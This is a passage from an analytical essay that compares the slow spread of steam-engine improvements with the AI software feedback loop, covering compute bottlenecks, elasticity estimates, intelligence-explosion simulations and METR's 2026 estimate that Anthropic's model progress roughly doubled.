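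The supply of skilled AI researchers grows slowly. New researchers learn which problems are worth working on much as apprentices learned a craft, by working for years with someone who already knows. A doctorate usually takes four to six years. Developers compete for the best people as fiercely as engine builders did, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each. Meta probably wanted them partly for what they knew about their employers' methods, as foreign recruiters had wanted British craftsmen.

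Automating the junior work could make the shortage worse. The Information expects OpenAI to offer few human internships, and some of today's interns would have become senior researchers in the 2030s. This won't matter if AI acquires good judgement within a few years. If it doesn't, developers will have cut back the apprenticeships that produce senior researchers just as they came to depend on those researchers.

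The hardware loop needs other kinds of workers. Electricians wire data centres and power plants, and in the United States their apprenticeships usually take four or five years. Chip factories need technicians who can install and adjust extremely precise machines. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by a year because it couldn't find enough workers with the experience to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to train the local staff, much as British mechanics once set up mills in France.

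AI companies can overcome a shortage of electricians for a while by paying more than other builders, because chips account for most of a data centre's cost and higher wages would add little to the total. The cotton industry did the same in the 1790s, when Rennie complained that it had taken many of London's best clockmakers. This works only while the industry is small compared with the trades it hires from. Experienced chip-factory technicians are harder to get this way, because few other industries employ people with the same skills.

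Copying a model doesn't produce more of these workers, since their jobs need hands as well as knowledge. A model could still make each of them more useful, for example by diagnosing a faulty machine from its data or guiding a trainee through a repair. Manufacturers can also assemble more of a data centre's electrical equipment in factories, which leaves less for electricians to do on site, much as Boulton and Watt's standard parts reduced their erectors' work.

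## Experiments, and whether more researchers can replace more compute

Copying a model gives a developer more researchers, but they still need chips to test their ideas. If they can learn enough from fewer or smaller experiments, the software loop could speed up enormously on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, research might never go more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many researchers the developer runs. The evidence is inconclusive, but researchers on both sides of the debate put the chance of the most extreme speed-up below 50%.

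### Trials on full-size engines

Small models could mislead steam engineers about how a new design would perform at a mine, because they wasted much more heat than full-size engines. In the winter of 1763–64 Watt repaired a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow and found that it ran out of steam after a few strokes, partly because of its size. A cylinder a tenth as long and a tenth as wide holds a thousandth as much steam but has a hundredth as much metal surface, so each unit of steam touches ten times as much cold metal. The model was still useful to Watt, because the puzzle led him towards the separate condenser.

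Engineers therefore tested most changes on full-size engines, which took about a year to build. Even then, they had to wait for results. Cornish pumping engines ran day and night, and high-pressure steam strained the valves, the beam and the pump rods. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* explains that some faults appeared only after long use, and that changing one part often forced the engineer to change others.

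Theory was little help. Engineers thought of steam as something that pushed, and did not yet understand that the engine turned heat into work. They could not explain well why letting high-pressure steam expand in the cylinder saved coal. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory, which treated heat as a fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million. The best Cornish engines had already passed that figure, so Palmer concluded that the results reported from Cornwall would break the laws of nature. A year later Robert Armstrong, a boiler expert, called the Cornish reports "gross exaggerations" and told Lancashire engineers that they had nothing to learn from Cornwall.

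The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a better theory in 1824, but few people read it. Physicists did not work out the laws of thermodynamics until around 1850, after the duty of Cornish engines had stopped rising.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

Cornish mine owners made up for the lack of theory by pooling their results. In 1811 they began paying Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to publish a monthly report on the county's working pumping engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's duty, technical details and operating methods. An engineer planning a new engine could see which designs performed best and make a small change to one of them instead of starting from a guess.

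The economic historian Robert Allen calls this *collective invention*. His first example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm built a blast furnace to a new design, it told its competitors how the furnace performed. If the change had worked, the next firm to build a furnace took it further. These experiments cost little because the firms needed the furnaces anyway, but an industry that experiments this way can learn no faster than it builds new plant.

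Competitors in Cornwall had good reasons to share information. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the whole district. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a good result in the *Reporter* helped an engineer get the next job.

Inventors who wanted to charge for their ideas did badly in Cornwall. Arthur Woolf returned there in 1812 and offered mines his patented engine in exchange for a share of the coal it saved, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most mines waited to adopt it until the patent ran out in 1818. Woolf didn't patent the improved valve he invented in 1823. In the early 1840s an engine patented by James Sims had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but other mines avoided the design because they would have had to pay for it.

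Patent records fit this account. Nuvolari counts 128 British steam engine patents before 1813, of which Cornish inventors took out 12, including Woolf's. They took out only 9 of the 1,007 patents between 1813 and 1852, when Cornwall had the most efficient engines in Britain. The first period was almost three times as long, so Cornish inventors weren't patenting less often, but they hardly took part in the boom in patenting elsewhere.

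Nuvolari finds that the duty of both the best and the average engines began to rise steadily soon after the reports started, and kept rising until about 1846. The timing suggests that sharing helped, but not how much, because coal was expensive in Cornwall and engineers were learning to use high-pressure steam in the same years. Even with a monthly report, the average engine's duty took about twenty years to double.

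Other districts didn't copy the system successfully. Lancashire's textile mills considered similar reports, but the idea led to nothing until the Manchester Steam Users' Association began inspecting boilers in 1855. The association showed its results to members with firms identified only by number, and few steam users joined.

### Quick experiments and scarce chips

AI researchers can get an answer much sooner. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second can train a tiny model with 10^18 operations in 17 minutes. But larger tests soon occupy all of a developer's chips. Suppose its next big training run will take 10^27 operations, or about four months on 100,000 such chips. A test at 1% of that scale would keep 4,000 chips busy for a month. With another 100,000 chips for research, the developer could run only 25 of these tests at once, no matter how many AI researchers it had.

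Within one company, AI researchers can share results even faster than Cornish engineers did. A developer can give every copy of a model the results of yesterday's experiments, whereas an engineer had to wait for the next monthly report. Secrecy prevents this sharing between companies.

Small experiments can mislead AI researchers too. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes him and gives examples of the opposite problem. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very important with larger models. A researcher who tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

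### How a fixed input sets a ceiling

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a developer minimizing its costs will raise its compute per researcher by roughly σ%. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They are complements when σ is below 1, and a fixed amount of compute then caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

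The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is the pace of research, K is research compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Let K and L both equal 1 today, so Y is also 1.

Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5) and ρ is −0.4, which means σ is about 0.7. If compute stays at 1 while the number of researchers grows without limit, L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero. This leaves

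Y = 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

**Unlimited researchers would therefore make research at most 5.7 times as fast.** The table shows how the result depends on ρ.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

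The rows hardly differ for the first tenfold increase in researchers, so a developer could learn little about its ceiling from the early speed-up. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.4, raising that weight from half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8.

The ceiling limits the pace of research effort. Progress could still slow down after research reached it, because of diminishing returns.

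### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff, then

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

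Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers close substitutes. A shortage of chips would then not necessarily stop the software loop.

But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they took to be proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

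The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they did this because compute was cheap, they were probably using it in place of staff. If they did it even though each useful experiment cost more, they probably had no substitute for those experiments.

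Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects how staff numbers changed with prices and model size. Whitfill and Wu accept that it could be badly wrong.

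The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. The latter is below the threshold of 1, although Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research at about 300 times today's pace, which is too high to matter for a long time.

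Whitfill and Wu find that, with σ below 1, the software loop could keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find over time. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could also produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible. They plan to run randomised trials to measure σ directly. A trial that gave similar researchers different amounts of compute would be much better evidence than company accounts.

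### Whether compute would stop the software loop

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software loop would probably stall for lack of compute. Earlier work, including Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, treated research effort as the only input and found that the loop could accelerate if returns to research were high enough. With effort as the only input, acceleration seemed about as likely as not. But researchers also need data from experiments. In AI, compute for experiments and software efficiency have both grown 3× to 4× a year, faster than in other kinds of software, which suggests that the experiments mattered.

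Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. A value that low would stop the software loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Programmers had also automated much of their own work without causing a software explosion, although that was before AI agents did most of the coding at leading developers. Epoch AI called all this evidence low-quality and concluded that a software explosion was unlikely but possible.

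Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His most convincing objection is that estimates from manufacturing tell us little about a software loop. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold, while a software loop could raise the ratio of researchers to compute many thousandfold. Nobody has tested the CES formula over that range. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who think better or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher.

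Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well until it has changed its methods, which may take years. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

He also lists ways to get more from the same chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, choose better ones and make their code run faster. Given these options, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Both views are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers. Choosing experiments well also takes judgement that AI agents still lacked in the 2026 study of open-ended research.

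Forethought treats the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 as unimportant in the early stages of a software loop. The difference is small for the first hundredfold increase in researchers, but after a thousandfold increase, research is about three times as fast with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2. After a hundred-thousandfold increase, the speed-up is 316-fold with ρ at 0 and 20-fold with ρ at −0.2.

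Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that better algorithms improve the leading models too, and that researchers need to experiment on models close to the frontier. The number of near-frontier experiments would then stay the same.

Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

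This reply is weaker than it looks, because efficiency could keep rising even while researchers were discovering less if much of the measured progress came from using old inventions at larger scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggested. Epoch AI points out that models of the software loop leave out this effect of scale, and so probably overestimate the contribution of research effort.

Some evidence also suggests that major discoveries need large experiments. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the most valuable advances. But human researchers had a growing supply of chips, so they had little reason to look for the best ideas that need only small experiments. AI researchers would have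 a strong reason to look for those ideas if their supply of chips were fixed.

Better data may offer another way around the bottleneck. Epoch AI notes that improvements in data may depend less on scale than improvements in algorithms do, and that AI researchers might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for models to learn from, though nobody knows how much progress this could bring.

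The two sides are closer on the probabilities than on the arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, 100,000-fold in under a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives about a 15% chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year. Both sides think a much smaller speed-up, which would still be dramatic, is more likely.

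### Simulating a loop on fixed chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for the software loop in 2025, arguing that if AI took over all AI research, progress could plausibly accelerate without more chips. Their case rests mainly on estimates of *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. They assumed σ equals 1, which means a fixed supply of compute would slow research but never put a ceiling on it.

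Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns this case into a simulation. It begins with an estimate of *r* from computer vision, the field with the best data, and adjusts it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies of the same model | 2.8 |
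| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Progress gets harder before AI takes over all the research | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments multiply the estimate by almost 3, and the downward ones divide it by slightly more than 3. A modest error in any one adjustment could move the result to the other side of 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore let *r* vary from 0.4 to 3.6.

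The simulation starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold overnight. Davidson and Houlden assume that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8. They based the range partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a speed-up of about 10, and partly on interviews in which researchers guessed that they would make only 40% less progress with a tenth of the compute.

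Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Here, a year of AI progress means a year at the recent pace, which came from software and compute together. They assume that each contributed half, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress.

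The initial speed-up explains these results almost entirely. To make six years of software progress in one year, software only has to improve six times as fast. About 60% of the assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above 6, when measured on the logarithmic scale that Davidson and Houlden use. For ten years of progress the speed-up has to be 20, and 17% of the range lies above that. **A simulation with no further acceleration at all would therefore give nearly the same chances.**

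Feedback has little effect on the average result because it can either speed progress up or slow it down. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. As software approaches its limits, *r* declines, and it falls below 1 a sixth of the way there. In the runs where *r* starts below 1, progress slows from the beginning. The simulation is therefore good evidence about what a large initial speed-up would lead to, but weak evidence that the loop would amplify itself.

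The strength of the compute bottleneck depends on the disputed value of σ, and it affects the speed-up from the first day, not only after software has improved many times over. Using σ = 1 and allowing for some duplicated work among the 30 AI systems, Davidson and Houlden calculate an initial speed-up of about 15, one of several estimates behind their range. With the same inputs, the CES formula gives 7.5 if ρ is −0.2 and 4.3 if ρ is −0.4. At −0.4, the initial speed-up is too small to produce three years of progress in one.

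How far software can improve is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times more efficient. They add further gains from better data and from algorithms free of the brain's biological limits, for a total gain of between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. They acknowledge that many of these figures are guesses.

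Some assumptions probably make the simulated progress too fast. The simulation leaves out pauses to check that a new model is safe or to consider legal risks. It also has AI take over all the research at once, although weaker systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. But holding compute constant makes progress too slow, since developers would almost certainly keep adding chips. When Davidson and Houlden let AI take over gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because the simulation started from an earlier point, with more left to discover.

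### Waiting for training runs

A better training method can't produce a better AI researcher until the developer has used it to train a model, and training a leading model takes months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that three years of recent progress equals a thousandfold rise in effective compute. To achieve that rise in one year with four-month runs, a developer could train three models in sequence, each with ten times the effective compute of the last. With eight-month runs, the developer could finish only one model in the year, and it would need the full thousandfold increase.

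The developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a quarter of the compute of a four-month run. If algorithms have become four times as efficient, the one-month run produces a model as good as the four-month run did before, but no better.

In one version of Forethought's simulation, training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software, so if the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six. The chances hardly change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten. Progress accelerates more slowly, but it also slows down more gently, because the developer can go back to longer training runs.

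That version holds only if developers can keep shortening their runs as fast as they need to. This may get harder because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. A mistake that appears only near the end of a run could also delay a developer by weeks. However, many improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Developers can train an existing model further, or improve the software tools it uses, in days or weeks.

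Ordering and building a Watt engine took only about three times as long as a four-month training run. The bigger difference is how much researchers can learn while they wait. A Cornish engineer could read monthly reports on other mines' engines, while an AI developer can finish thousands of small experiments during one run. How much faster the software loop can go therefore depends heavily on whether those experiments predict what will work in the largest models.

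## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast as before, and AI's help with the research is probably the main reason. By contrast, British coal mines used steam engines for more than a century before coal output began to grow much faster. But a feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep that pace rising, and one year of data is too little to show whether AI's loop is strong enough.

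### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

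METR tracked progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the later rise was smaller than it looks. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to real ability. Overall,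 METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. With only public models, the scores could instead reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, while the smaller, later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out the single jump, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A mixture is still possible, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well.

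Anthropic had reached a similar figure but described it differently in public. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

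The difference matters because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

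### How much of the speed-up is AI's doing

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

A rough calculation supports METR on compute. On the ECI, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. If AECI behaves the same way, going from 15 points a year to 29 takes about three extra doublings a year, so training compute would have needed to grow about 40× a year instead of 5×. Anthropic's total computing power is probably growing only about 6× a year. Anthropic could have put a larger share of its chips into one huge run, but METR's staff had the training records and would have seen that.

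The evidence for the 80% figure is mostly secret. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose this and to state its main conclusions, but it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of what might slow progress next. Outsiders therefore have to take largely on trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

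One rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up a competitor. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes comments on METR's report, points out that the pace of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their doubling came in late 2025 and looks much the same. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were still poor at research.

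This could also explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, since the old trend then includes OpenAI's earlier speed-up. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. But METR says AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued, and readers can't check that claim without the redacted evidence.

Another possibility is that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiments use research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to expand research compute to match. In the formula Tadepalli uses,

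software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute both grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the two together account for METR's 80%, AI labour alone accounts for about 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no record of it, so the size of this correction is a guess, though its direction is probably right. AI may have been the reason for buying the extra chips, but they are an outside input, so a speed-up that needs them isn't self-sustaining.

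### From faster progress to faster research

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it has sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is triple its earlier rate. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, its progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

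Software progress depends on both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and research compute hasn't grown any faster than before, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour each month. Cotra guesses that the current labour figure is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

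The second step depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and on Tadepalli's point about extra chips. If research compute rose in step with labour, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs only 2 to 3 times as much labour. Cotra's figure of 10 could therefore be several times too high even if METR's estimate is correct.

A tenfold gain in this sense means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten, including thinking, reading and meetings, which is different from having ten times the staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and says it is very unlikely that Mythos produced even a fourfold gain. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's result suggests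 that his forecast was too low, though it doesn't confirm the staff's own estimates.

Counting lines of code exaggerates how much AI has sped up research, because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that if research depended equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stayed the same, 8 times the code would produce √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but only if a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. A line may be less useful now, because AI may write longer code than a person would, and people use it to write programs that weren't worth the trouble before.

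In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. METR has some doubts about even those figures. Value can rise less than speed because people do more of a task when it becomes quick, including the parts that matter least.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

A doubled pace doesn't mean the loop can keep accelerating by itself. Naam (2026) argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology has, and says forecasters have often been too cautious about it.

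Naam draws on a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. In their model, the loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is the *r* of the earlier models, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

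Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself only if each point adds at least about 15% to research effort. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, which doubles algorithmic efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues use two Anthropic models to estimate how much each extra point in a model's score has added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. AI had no clear benefit for engineers at that time, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff said it made them 4 times as productive. Sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply to about 4, so the estimate is about 9% per point.

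Before rounding, that gives a feedback strength of 0.56. Each doubling of efficiency leads to another 0.56 of a doubling, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times is much larger, but the formula gives the same result if AI multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That is possible, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort.

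METR's measurement offers a way to check these figures. Even a loop that can't sustain itself makes progress faster while outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing. With a feedback strength of 0.5, each unit of progress leads to another half unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two. In general, the pace rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − feedback strength)

| Feedback strength | How much stronger it would have to be | Lasting speed-up |
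|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.29 | 3.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.47 | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.64 | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 or more | Already strong enough | No fixed limit |

**A feedback loop about half as strong as sustained acceleration requires would double the pace of progress, which would then stop accelerating.** METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up corresponds to a loop strength of 0.47, and even the top of its confidence interval, 2.8, corresponds to only 0.64, below the required 1. Naam's figure implies a speed-up of no more than 1.25, so METR's later evidence suggests that Naam underestimated the loop's strength, but it doesn't contradict Naam's conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration.

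The table is based on the assumptions that the speed-up has levelled off and that AI caused all of it. If AI's effect is still growing, the loop is stronger than the table shows and could be self-sustaining, because the speed-up from a self-sustaining loop would also pass through 1.9 as it grew. If other causes contributed, the loop is weaker.

The threshold is very uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, while Cunningham and colleagues use 3×. At 10×, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to 7%, below the 9% they estimate, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew 5× a year and efficiency 3×, the threshold would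 rise to about 23%.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper predicts that the gain per point will rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The staff's reports don't show such a rise yet. Their estimate rose from 4 times in April to 12 times in the autumn, while the index, at its current pace, rose about 15 points. The estimate therefore grew by about 8% per point, about the same as before. But both estimates are informal guesses, so a change could easily have gone unnoticed.

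### Gains lost in each round

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI has become central to building AI, but expects each round of improvement to lose some of the gain. Lambert argues that as a developer adds more agents and compute, the agents repeat one another's work and more of the effort is wasted. Lambert therefore expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

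Some of the gain is lost because agents do best when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. A model with a lower error isn't always more useful or better at designing the next model. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

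Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved slowly. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, so it would look the same whether or not broad capabilities were also accelerating. Such uneven progress would fit the results of other tests, in which agents excelled at measurable goals but failed at open-ended research.

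Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that a field gets harder as people understand it better. Part of the evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. However, patents are a poor measure of progress, since Cornish engineers led Britain in efficiency while patenting very little.

METR's result is compatible with some loss in each round, since a feedback strength of 0.47 means that just over half of the gain disappears each time. It is even compatible with Lambert's straight line, because AECI now rises by a steady 29 points a year in METR's fit, which is still a straight line, though steeper than before.

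Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result makes a self-sustaining loop somewhat more likely. Higher index scores seem to have produced far more research labour than Davidson expected. The extra labour then sped up progress without an immediate shortage of compute for experiments, which counts against the most pessimistic views of the compute bottleneck. Some of the recent progress may also have come from improvements becoming easier to find, for instance in training models to reason, so that each unit of research effort achieves more.

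The middle link is the weakest part of this reply. If Anthropic expanded research compute, as Tadepalli suspects, the past year doesn't show what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't. Davidson also accepts that compute could run short later, and that some algorithms may work only at larger scale. Davidson is more confident that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, which could happen even if the loop never became self-sustaining.

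### How long steam took to show up in the figures

The effect of steam on growth took far longer to appear:

| | What arrived | Growth before | Growth after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal output | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 1.9% a year | 3.2% a year from 1831 | About 120 years |
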